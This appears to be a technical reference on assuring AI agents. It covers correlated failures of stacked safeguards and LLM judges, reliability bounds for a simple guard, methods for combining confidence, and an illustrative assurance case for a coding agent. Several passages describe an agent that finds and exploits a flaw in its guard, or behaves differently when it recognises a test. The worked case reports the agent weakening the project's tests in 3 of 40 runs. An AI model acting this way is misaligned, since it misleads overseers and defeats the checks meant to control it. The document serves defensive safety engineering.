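### Measurements on layered AI safeguards

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often five safeguards failed together when checking an agent's actions before they ran. One was AgentTrust's fixed rules, which look for patterns in an action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges. All five checked the same 560 actions, all of which they should have blocked.

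| Pair | Missed by each alone | Product | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, and two independent layers give n = 2. The rules and the judge in the table are equivalent to 2.1 independent layers, and the two judges are equivalent to 1.3.

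Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, as a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was worth about 1.3 layers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges comparing pairs of answers provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. Better models may not help either, because more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

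The favourable result for rules plus a judge is less certain. Yang found no significant dependence in these pairs but couldn't establish independence. For one pair, the data were compatible with one layer's odds of missing an action being ten times higher when the other layer had missed it. Most of the actions came from collections that the AgentTrust project had used to develop its rules. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the misses by the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

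Alotaibi and Ahmed used attackers who adapted. They put seven safeguards around each of two openly available models and recorded which of 100 harmful requests could succeed against each safeguard. The results for different safeguards were correlated, but much of this correlation came from some requests being easier to get through than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. On the model they mainly studied, two separate runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a measurably higher one. The correlation between safeguards therefore didn't by itself show that they shared a weakness. On the second model, attacks succeeded too rarely for a precise comparison.

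### A tested component backed by one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified. Their example was the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where two systems could each shut down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup was simple enough that it might have no design faults. They call such a component "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail in the relevant way, however long it runs.

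Let pA be the probability that component A fails on a given task, and pB the probability that component B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the two never fail together. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)
= pA × pB

The last step assumes that A is equally likely to fail on this task whether or not B has a flaw. That is reasonable for ordinary components, even if some tasks are much harder than others. B may fail mostly on hard tasks, but whether it has any flaw at all doesn't depend on the task.

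In the coding agent example, A is the agent, which fails if it tries to merge a change without approval, and B is the guard that refuses such merges. Suppose tests support a failure rate of at most 0.001 per task for A, and B has a 1% chance of containing a flaw. The chance that both fail is then at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per task, or an average of at most 0.1 failures in a year of 10,000 tasks.

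This average combines a 99% chance that the guard is perfect and no unapproved merge ever gets through with a 1% chance that it is flawed, in which case the company could see about ten unapproved merges in the year. If each task instead carried an independent risk of 0.00001, the company would have a 10% chance of at least one failure in the year. With the guard, that chance is at most about 1%, but a first failure would prove that the guard is flawed, so more would be likely to follow. Other companies using the same guard would have the same flaw.

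Both inputs are uncertain, and Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule for combining them, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the company is 95% confident that pA is below 0.001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.01, it can be at least 85% confident that the joint rate is below 0.00001. The figure for pB is harder to defend. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for simple software that engineers had analysed thoroughly, but admitted that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities.

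### One mistaken assumption behind both

The test result and the guard may rely on the same assumption. Suppose both treat a mark in the repository as proof that a person approved a change, but an automated job can also set that mark. The guard would then let unapproved changes through, and the testers would have counted attempts to merge them as legitimate, so the rate of 0.001 would be wrong as well.

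Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that something defeats both components:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

If C is 0.1%, the bound rises from 0.00001 to about 0.001. Almost all of it comes from C, so making the guard ten times more trustworthy would hardly change the total. The formula is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that a shared mistake makes both components fail on every task. Littlewood and Rushby's own example sets C at 0.00001, a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about shared causes of failure, and C still accounts for half of the total risk.

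Such a mistake can go unnoticed even in a carefully designed system. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped during a flight over Europe, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever appeared healthier. The chosen computer had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device also monitored the fuel, but the warning system used its output only if both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both failures to the same mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health.

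### An agent that looks for the flaw

An agent's aims can make safeguards' failures dependent even if the safeguards share no assumption. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that earlier work on security treated an adversary as the common cause of failure, because it can look for weaknesses that the safeguards share. An agent can be that adversary if it wants something the guard forbids. The implications for Littlewood and Rushby's bound are this reference's own analysis.

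The bound assumes that a flaw in the guard doesn't affect how often the agent misbehaves. A fuel pump can't notice that its monitor is broken, but a capable agent might notice a flaw in its guard and act differently because of it. For example, an agent that seeks a high score might normally leave the merge function alone, but use it on bugs it can't fix once it finds that the guard accepts a malformed request. The last step of the derivation then fails, and the company has to stop one line earlier:

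P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

If the agent finds any flaw that exists and then misbehaves in 5% of tasks, the bound is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, 50 times the original figure. If it misbehaved in every task, the bound would be 0.01, and the agent's good record in tests would not lower it.

| Assumption (illustrative) | Bound per task | Average in 10,000 tasks | What the average consists of |
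|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the guard doesn't affect the agent | 0.00001 | 0.1 | A 1% chance of about 10 failures |
| The same, with a 0.1% chance of a shared mistake | 0.001 | 10 | Mostly a 0.1% chance that every task fails |
| The agent finds the flaw and exploits it in 5% of tasks | 0.0005 | 5 | A 1% chance of about 500 failures |

Ordinary tests may not reveal the third situation. If the testers replaced the guard with a stand-in, the agent never had the chance to find the real guard's flaw, so the rate of 0.001 from those tests is for an agent with nothing to exploit.

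### Design choices that reduce dependence

Yang's results favour combining safeguards that work in different ways over using several of the same kind. A safeguard's accuracy by itself is a poor guide to how much it adds to the others. When Yang extended AgentTrust's rules to cover cloud software, the extended rules missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but panels of three judges had already caught all the additional actions these rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions by itself, yet it caught two or three that each panel had missed. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that a safety technique is disproportionately valuable if its failures aren't highly correlated with those of other techniques.

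It also helps if the safeguards use different information. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, gives the example of a cooling failure that can show up in flow, pressure or temperature readings. For the coding agent, the guard could read approvals from the reviewers' own system instead of the repository. The reviewer could look at the code before reading the agent's description of it. Two people could also write separate lists of harmful changes, one for the scanner and one for the reviewer.

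Superficial differences between safeguards do less to prevent shared failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would not greatly reduce the faults that lead to such failures. Testing can even make safeguards more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can improve each version of a program while making the versions less diverse. The company would run this risk if it tuned the scanner and trained the reviewers on the same past mistakes.

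The guard should be simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect, and it should check what the company cares about. Littlewood and Rushby warn that software often meets a detailed specification that is wrong, so they recommend monitoring properties from the system's overall safety argument. For example, checking just before release that a named person approved this exact version would catch errors in the merge process that a check on the merge command could miss.

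The company can reduce dependence that comes from the agent's aims by making flaws harder to find and the search for them easier to notice. It can withhold the guard's code, which the agent doesn't need to read. If the guard suspends the task and alerts a person after a few refused requests, the agent has few chances to learn which requests the guard allows.

### How to measure dependence

The direct method is to give both safeguards the same harmful cases and count how often both miss them. Suppose testers plant 1,000 harmful changes, and a scanner and a reviewer each miss 100. If their misses are independent, about ten changes should get past both. If 60 do, the joint failure rate is 6%, and the second safeguard stops only 40% of what the first one misses.

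Good safeguards are harder to assess because they rarely fail. If two safeguards have miss rates of 0.01 and 0.05, the product of those rates is 0.0005. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is no higher than that, the testers would need about 6,000 planted changes without a joint miss. Harder changes produce more failures to study, but the resulting rate applies only to that harder mix. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly protected model for their main experiment because correlations are undefined when a safeguard never fails.

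They also separate three questions that testers can easily confuse. Attacking each safeguard separately shows which kinds of harm can get past each one, but the attacker may use a different input each time. Giving the same input to all the safeguards shows whether they fail together on it. Attacking the complete system shows what the company will face, which neither of the other tests predicts. In their experiments, estimates based on measuring safeguards one at a time were too low whenever the data allowed a comparison. In one comparison, the full set also refused 83% of harmless requests, although the separate measurements had predicted 60%.

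Some of Yang's judges could pass a case to a human instead of blocking it, and five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether such a case counted as caught. The company therefore has to decide whether a person will be there to deal with these cases. It should also record which model answered each request. In Yang's study, a different version from the one requested answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches, and usually only the recorded model name revealed this.

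These counts don't measure whether the agent would exploit a flaw in its guard. To test this, the company can plant a flaw in a copy of the guard, inside an isolated copy of the repository, and compare the agent's behaviour with and without the flaw. If the agent tries to merge unapproved changes in 0.1% of tasks with the sound guard and 5% with the flawed one, the company should use 5% in the bound. The planted flaw should be realistic, because the agent might recognise an obvious one as a test.

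## Combining confidence from different lines of evidence

The formulas for joint failure require inputs such as a 1% chance that the coding agent's guard contains a flaw. The guard either has a flaw or doesn't, so this figure describes what the company knows about it. The company is therefore unsure whether the system will fail on a given task and, separately, whether the argument that it rarely fails is correct.

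*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares the second uncertainty to trust in a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine. If one in 20 of the forecaster's past sunshine forecasts was wrong, listeners can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% is a property of the forecasting process, not the weather. Engineers use "confidence" in this sense to mean an assessor's probability that a claim is true, and "doubt" to mean the remaining probability.

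### A proof and a test campaign for one claim

A two-legged argument can reduce doubt about a claim by supporting it with two separate bodies of evidence. British engineers used one for the reactor protection software at Sizewell B. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), Bloomfield and Littlewood calculated how much confidence a second leg can add.

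Suppose the claim is that the guard lets through fewer than one in 1,000 requests for an unapproved merge. The testing leg assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. The proof leg assumes that the formal specification captures what the company means by approval. Let pA and pB be the probabilities that these assumptions are false, and let a be the doubt that remains after clean tests even if the testing assumption is true. Bloomfield and Littlewood pessimistically treat a leg with a false assumption as worthless. With all three values at 0.1, the limits on doubt are

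tests alone: a(1 − pA) + pA = 0.19
proof alone: pB = 0.1
both, if the assumptions are independent: 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.019

Confidence is therefore at least 81% with the tests, 90% with the proof and 98.1% with both. More tests would reduce a but not pA, so even unlimited testing alone would leave 10% doubt.

Bloomfield and Littlewood consider independence unlikely. If the company found that its tests misrepresented real requests, it would have reason to wonder whether it had also misunderstood approval when it wrote the specification. If the chance that both assumptions are false is 5%, instead of the 1% that independence implies, confidence falls to 94.5%. If the two assumptions are always false together, confidence is 90%, and the tests add no confidence beyond what the proof provides. A single test failure would also refute a proof that the guard has no faults, leaving the tests as the only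 leg.

### How good news can lower confidence

Adding a second line of argument can make the first less convincing, whereas adding a second safeguard that blocks harm can't make the first less effective. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) showed this with a Bayesian network, a model of which uncertain quantities depend on which others. The network includes the system's failure rate, the specification, and the oracle, which is whatever tells the testers whether a result is correct. An error in the specification can also make the oracle wrong, and so affect both lines of argument.

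This link strongly affects the network's results. In one example, an assessor gives a 20% chance that the specification is wrong, and the system passes a proof and 4,602 tests. The doubt that the failure rate is below 0.001 is 0.022% if the oracle is sure to be right whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times higher, if the oracle is sure to be wrong in those cases.

Two further examples show a large and a small benefit from the second leg. They also differ in some other settings.

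| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt with proof | Doubt with tests | Doubt with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, where independence would give 17.5% | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 10%, where independence would give 4% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |

In another example, adding a successful proof to clean tests lowers confidence:

| Evidence | Confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.001 |
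|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful proof | 96.59% |
| 10,006 clean tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

The explanation lies in what the assessor believed beforehand. The assessor was almost sure that the system had some fault, and that a proof against a correct specification would reveal it. With a correct specification, the system therefore had only about a 0.85% chance of passing. With a wrong specification, the model assumes that any system passes. The assessor initially gave a wrong specification a probability of 0.034%, so by Bayes' rule

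P(specification wrong | proof succeeds) = 0.00034 × 1 / (0.00034 × 1 + 0.99966 × 0.0085) ≈ 3.85%

The successful proof makes a wrong specification more than 100 times as likely as before. This assessor also believes that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, which would pass a bad system in every test. The proof therefore makes the 10,006 tests less convincing, and they had been the main reason for confidence. Without those tests, the proof raises confidence, because a system that passes against a correct specification is almost certainly perfect.

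The reversal in this example depends on three conditions. Success was more likely if an assumption was false than if it was true. The same false assumption would also have undermined the other evidence. The other evidence had already produced high confidence.

Littlewood and Wright call some of the values in this example unlikely, and they don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs. Their pessimistic assumption that a wrong specification lets everything pass also strengthens the effect. They prove that, in their model, clean tests cannot lower confidence that a system never fails, because a perfect system passes every test.

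The company could meet a milder version of this problem with its own tests. Suppose it thinks there is a 2% chance that its automatic judge can't detect harmful changes, and a 10% chance that a working judge would report no failures in 3,000 runs. If the judge reports no failures, the probability that it can't detect harmful changes rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17%. The company should measure the judge's miss rate before it relies on the result.

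### A cautious calculation for a guard

Bayesian calculations normally require a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can specify with much confidence. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) require only the probability P that a component is fault-free, or perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. They assign the remaining probability, 1 − P, to whichever failure rates make the prediction worst, and prove that the worst case puts all of it on a single failure rate q.

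Suppose the guard correctly handles n test requests. The expected failure rate on the next request is then

E = (1 − P) q (1 − q)ⁿ / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

If q is large, the clean tests have almost ruled it out. If q is tiny, the guard would hardly ever fail anyway. The most harmful value lies in between, close to 1/n. To find it, write x for nq and use the approximation (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−x). Setting the derivative to zero gives

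x = 1 + [(1 − P)/P] e^(−x)

and the largest possible value of E is (x − 1)/n. For P = 0.9, x is about 1.039, so 3,000 clean tests limit the expected failure rate to 0.039/3,000, or about 0.000013.

| Prior probability that the guard is fault-free (illustrative) | Most harmful q | Limit on the expected failure rate | Chance of no failure in the next 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00035 | 0.000013 | At least 95% |
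| 0.5 | 0.00043 | 0.00009 | At least 69% |

The last column needs its own worst case, with a smaller q, because a rarer fault has more chances to appear over a longer period. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior that is cautious for one prediction may not be cautious for another.

They also warn against a prior that only looks cautious. An assessor with no information might spread the remaining belief evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1. A short clean run would then remove nearly all the doubt, because this prior implies that a faulty guard fails half the time on average, and a guard that bad would fail in the first few tests. With P = 0.5, the expected failure rate after 3,000 clean tests would be about 0.0000001, more than 800 times lower than the cautious limit.

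The limits in the table hold only if the tests are independent and resemble the requests the guard will receive. An agent that searches for a flaw breaks the second condition. But if "fault-free" covers every request the agent could make, the guard still has probability P of never failing.

If the guard fails once in testing, the probability that it is fault-free drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because when a supposedly faultless product fails, people normally withdraw it and look for the cause.

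The company still has to justify the value of P. It could cite similar guards by the same developer that have never failed, or evidence of how many faults the developer's checks usually catch. Either source can show only that nobody found a fault in the earlier products, not that they had none. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore also allow the favourable part of the prior to be a very low failure rate instead of zero.

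They expect fault-freeness to be achievable mainly for inherently simple products, which excludes most language models. No complete specification says which code changes are harmful, so nobody can prove that a model never proposes one. Testers have usually already seen the model, or a similar one, fail. Developers also have no track record of faultless earlier models. A harm might be an exception if a sound inability argument covers it.

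The version with a low failure rate is easier to apply to the coding agent's model, but gives a weaker result. Suppose the company is 90% confident that the model fails once in 10,000 tasks, and the other 10% is assigned to whichever failure rate would make the expected rate after testing highest. After 3,000 clean tests, the expected failure rate is still about 0.00011 per task, or roughly one failure a year.

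### Adding up doubts

The guard is only one part of the case for the coding agent. Suppose the whole case needs ten subclaims to be true, and the company is 95% confident in each. If the company doesn't know how the subclaims are related, it can add the ten 5% doubts to get a maximum total doubt of 50%, so its confidence in the whole case should be at least 50%. If the subclaims are independent, its confidence should be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The maximum is 95%, which requires the ten subclaims to be always true or false together.

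*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied both calculations to part of an inability argument about serious cyberattacks. This part had seven components, and each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. The researchers doubted that anyone could justify that much confidence in judgements about future events, and expected a complete safety case to be harder still. They had language models play a panel of experts to make the estimates easier to reproduce. They concluded that quantifying confidence is difficult, but that attempting it can improve a safety case. They left open whether practical methods could reach the confidence needed for catastrophic harms, and suggested that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help.

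Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed both calculations as part of Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging assurance cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either for general use. The totals come out very low and largely ignore the structure of the argument. They now choose a formula according to what the subclaims do. With confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% in three subclaims, the choice makes a large difference:

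| Role of the three subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their relation is unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but their support overlaps completely | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, with independent doubts | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

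Bloomfield and Rushby reworked an example from the 2025 safety-case study, the claim that a developer would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. The study's confidence was 48% for detecting an attack in time, 81% for then revising the safety case and 56% for taking the system offline after that. The doubts add up to 115%, which leaves a confidence of 0, while multiplying the three confidences gives 21.8%. They argue that the product is exact here because each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

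The new method can also give odd results. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence and an analysis of the code gives 90%, which would combine to 99.5% if the doubts about each were independent. They then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are diverse, and get just under 90%, which is less than testing gave alone. This multiplication assumes that the evidence gives no support if the methods aren't diverse, but overlap alone could at worst return the figure to 95%.

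### Belief functions and subjective logic

A probability of 50% that the guard is sound could mean that strong evidence points both ways, or that nobody has looked. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases. An assessor divides a total weight of 1 among "sound", "flawed" and "uncommitted". The belief in "sound" is the weight assigned to it, and its plausibility is the total weight not assigned to "flawed".

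Suppose, for illustration, that a code review gives 0.8 to "sound" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. A test report gives 0.5 to "sound" and 0.2 to "flawed", and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies every pair of weights:

| | Tests: sound, 0.5 | Tests: flawed, 0.2 | Tests: uncommitted, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review: sound, 0.8 | Sound, 0.40 | Conflict, 0.16 | Sound, 0.24 |
| Review: uncommitted, 0.2 | Sound, 0.10 | Flawed, 0.04 | Uncommitted, 0.06 |

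The rule discards the conflict and divides the other weights by the remaining 0.84. The combined belief that the guard is sound is 0.74/0.84, or 0.88, and its plausibility is 0.95.

Subjective logic also works with three numbers, which it calls belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses it to carry confidence up an argument, with different rules for independent and dependent evidence. For independent sources, the combined belief is

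b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

where u is each source's uncertainty. For dependent sources, an averaging rule drops the last term of the denominator. The review and the test report then give three different results:

| Rule | Sound | Flawed | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Subjective logic, independent evidence | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Subjective logic, dependent evidence | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

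The assessor therefore still has to decide whether the sources are independent, as with ordinary probabilities.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The doctors agree only on the tumour, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict, so the tumour becomes certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

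Defenders of the theory reply that the inputs are at fault. Each doctor completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis, and if both were right to do so, only a tumour remains. If each doctor instead leaves 10% uncommitted, to allow for being wrong, the same rule gives the tumour about 1% and the other two diagnoses about 47% each. The amount of conflict the rule discards is also a warning, and an assessor who finds that two sources almost completely contradict each other should find out why before combining them.

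### Criticism of the published methods

Zadeh's example concerns one rule, but other methods have similar difficulties. In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals, including Bayesian networks and methods related to Dempster–Shafer theory. They knew of little evidence that any of the 12 would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents had rarely run controlled experiments or checked their methods against past cases, and most had presented one example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway searched for and found cases where the methods gave implausible answers.

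A weighted average can hide a gap in an argument. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, an argument covers three groups of hazards that account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%. The average is 90.5%. If nobody has examined the last group and its confidence is 0, the average is still 82.5%. A manager who sees only the average could miss that a class of hazard has no safeguards.

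Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples don't affect their method because the calculation starts only after assessors have accepted every subclaim as sound, so an unexamined group would already have stopped the process. This requirement protects against missing evidence, but it doesn't test whether the final number is accurate. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed experiments to check one inference of this kind, from confidence that software is fault-free to predictions of how long it will run without failing.

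Some methods also need more inputs than anyone can measure. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a network method in which a claim with ten supporting items needs 22 inputs: a degree of belief and an influence weight for each item, a figure for the doubt that the items leave unexplained, and a choice between requiring all the items and accepting any one of them. Few of these inputs would come from measurements.

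### Numbers, words and ranks

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue in *Confidence* that assessing a risk properly requires quantifying confidence in the claims behind it. Words can hide serious disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted "fair chance" differently during the planning. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, before which managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty, while engineers had expressed serious concerns in words.

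Numerical confidence estimates may be more useful for comparing versions of an argument than for deciding whether to deploy. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides by Rushby, recommends using them for comparison and rules out using them for overall decisions. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, which models software testing with invented probabilities, an incorrect system has a 33% chance of passing. If the testers first require a specification that is easy to test against, the chance falls to 13%. The percentages mean little in themselves, but comparing them suggests that the weak part of the argument is the oracle, the means of judging whether test results are correct.

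Ranks such as "low", "medium" and "high" avoid suggesting more precision than the evidence supports, and they suit the weakest-link rule, which needs only an order. They are less suited to long arguments because, as *Assurance 2.0* (2020) points out, assessors would need a rule for combining them, for example that 15 to 25 "highs" together make a "medium". Any such rule implicitly assigns numbers to the ranks. If "high" means 95%, the chance that ten "high" claims are all true could be as low as 50%.

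For the coding agent, the company could report the number of test runs and the resulting limit on the failure rate as figures, because anyone can check them. It could give its judgement of the specification as a rank, with the range of probabilities that the rank stands for, and repeat the calculation at both ends of that range. If the decision to deploy differs between the two ends, the company needs more evidence about the specification, which further clean tests won't provide.

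## Building an assurance case and keeping it valid

The person at the company who approves the coding agent needs to see how the evidence leads to the decision. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. According to *Assurance 2.0*, the next idea, in the 1970s, was that developers should also supply an argument explaining how a system's design, checks and tests together make it safe. In the 1990s engineers began to organise that argument around claims, each with its own evidence, and to draw it as a diagram.

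### Claims and evidence in Goal Structuring Notation

The most widely used notation for these diagrams is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). About three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form by 2014. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines the notation and draws on a thesis that Tim Kelly wrote at the University of York. A GSN diagram has six main elements:

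| Element | What it contains | Example for the coding agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | No change reaches production without approval |
| Strategy | How the goals below establish the goal above | Examine every route from the agent's branches to production |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The list of rights that the agent's account has |
| Context | Definitions and operating conditions | "Production" means the version that customers use |
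| Assumption | A statement that this argument doesn't support | Nobody has stolen a reviewer's password |
| Justification | The reason for choosing an approach | Routes are easier to list completely than attacks |

Arrows with solid heads lead from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads lead to context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal means the argument for it is unfinished. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* says each goal should be a single unambiguous statement, because a goal that combines two claims can look established when only one of them is.

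Astah's *Model Elements in GSN* defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". That makes assumptions easy to abuse, but Adelard, which makes assurance-case software, notes that an assumption can mark a question that someone else is responsible for settling. For example, the coding agent's case can assume that reviewers' accounts are secure if the company's account-security team has its own assurance case for that claim.

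### A reason for every step and a search for doubts

An arrow can hide a weak step. Suppose the company supports the claim "the agent can't merge its own changes" with the fact that the agent's account has no right to merge. The conclusion follows only if the agent can't use another account. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby ask the writer to justify every step and, where possible, to make it deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. This often requires a side claim with its own evidence, in this case that the agent can't use any other account. If the writer can't yet close a gap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim worded "something missing here", which keeps the gap visible because no evidence supports it.

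The evidence also has to distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure of this, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where e is the evidence and c the claim. The result is positive if the evidence favours the claim, zero if it is worthless, and negative if it counts against the claim. Take the earlier example of a coding agent that may behave well only when it recognises a test. Its 50 passes in recognised tests score zero, and its ten passes in unrecognised ones score 0.998.

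Bloomfield and Rushby usually advise against calculating such numbers, because asking the question is often enough. In their example, engineers had thoroughly checked a test oracle, but against the previous version of the system. The requirements had since changed slightly, and the check gave no information about the changed ones.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, which may still be true. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The case's writer has to show that a suspected defeater is harmless, or change the system or the argument. Some doubts always remain, but Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case once people have examined them and made a conscious decision about them, and no credible doubt would change the conclusion. They call such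 a case indefeasible. Nobody can prove that a search for defeaters was complete, so this standard depends heavily on who searched and how thoroughly.

### The coding agent's case

This illustrative case covers the deployment for ordinary bugs, in which the agent works on a copy of the repository without the unpublished vulnerability records. The first draft of the top claim is "The agent is safe to use on the live repository." The company replaces "safe", which nobody can check, with the absence of the three losses. This step needs a side claim that no other loss matters, but an engineer points out that the agent could also swamp the reviewers with poor pull requests. The company decides not to cover that loss, so it removes "safe" from the top claim and splits the rest into three branches.

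| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | No run discloses the software store's password or an unpublished vulnerability | The proxy that keeps the password outside the virtual machine, the network rules, the filtered copy of the repository, and a week of failed attempts to extract a fake secret | The hypervisor, host and proxy work; the store and the repository behave as described |
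| Approval | No change by the agent reaches production without a named person's approval | The rights of the agent's account, the repository's approval rule, and an inspection of the release jobs | Reviewers' accounts are secure |
| Review | At most one task in 1,000 leads to a harmful change that passes review | 3,000 clean test runs, planted changes that measure what the scanner and the reviewers miss, and experiments on the agent's dispositions | Test tasks resemble real ones; the agent behaves the same when it suspects a test |

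The claims about secrets and approval cover every run, so they are supported mainly by evidence about isolation and permissions. An actor model is relevant to these claims only for judging whether this agent could find a flaw in the enforcement, and the evidence for that judgement is the week of failed attacks.

No program can enforce the claim about review, so the company has to test it. The actor model helps the company decide whether the test results apply to live work. For this purpose, the company gave the agent the same bug reports with and without planted instructions, and separately gave it 40 bugs that can't be fixed.

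The company then looks for defeaters and finds seven.

| Defeater | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The store might accept uploads | Undercuts the secrets claim | Dismissed: the proxy allows only downloads, and an attempted upload failed |
| The filtered copy still contains the vulnerability records in its history of past changes | Rebuts the secrets claim | Resolved: the company now makes the copy without the history |
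| The agent could discover a new vulnerability and describe it in a public pull request | Undercuts the secrets claim | Accepted: the claim now covers only records on the company's list |
| A nightly job runs code from every branch on a machine that holds the release key | Rebuts the approval claim | Resolved: the job now runs only code that a person has approved |
| The 100 test scenarios aren't a sample of real bug reports | Undercuts the review claim | Unresolved: the claim shrinks to the test suite |
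| The agent may have recognised some tests | Undercuts the review claim | Accepted as a doubt, because nobody can measure it reliably |
| With bugs it couldn't fix, the agent weakened the project's tests in 3 of 40 runs | Rebuts the hypothesis that it only makes honest mistakes | Reduced: a second person reviews any pull request that changes existing tests |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests ranking open defeaters by how far they could lower confidence, whether they would break the argument's logic, how likely they are to be correct and how much work they take to settle. Under this ranking, the question about release jobs came first because it was quick to settle and could refute a whole branch of the argument.

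The fixes also change the deployment, so the company has to check whether its old test results still apply. The rule requiring an extra reviewer couldn't have changed the agent's behaviour in the tests, because the reviewer acts only after the agent has finished and the agent never learns of the rule. But the new copy of the repository might change how the agent works, because it lacks the history of past changes, which an agent can consult when looking for the cause of a bug. So the company repeats the 3,000 runs on the new copy, and the testers again find no harmful change.

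The evidence then supports these claims:

- No run of the ordinary-bug deployment, as recorded at approval, discloses the store's password or a listed vulnerability record.
- None of the agent's changes reaches production without a named person's approval.
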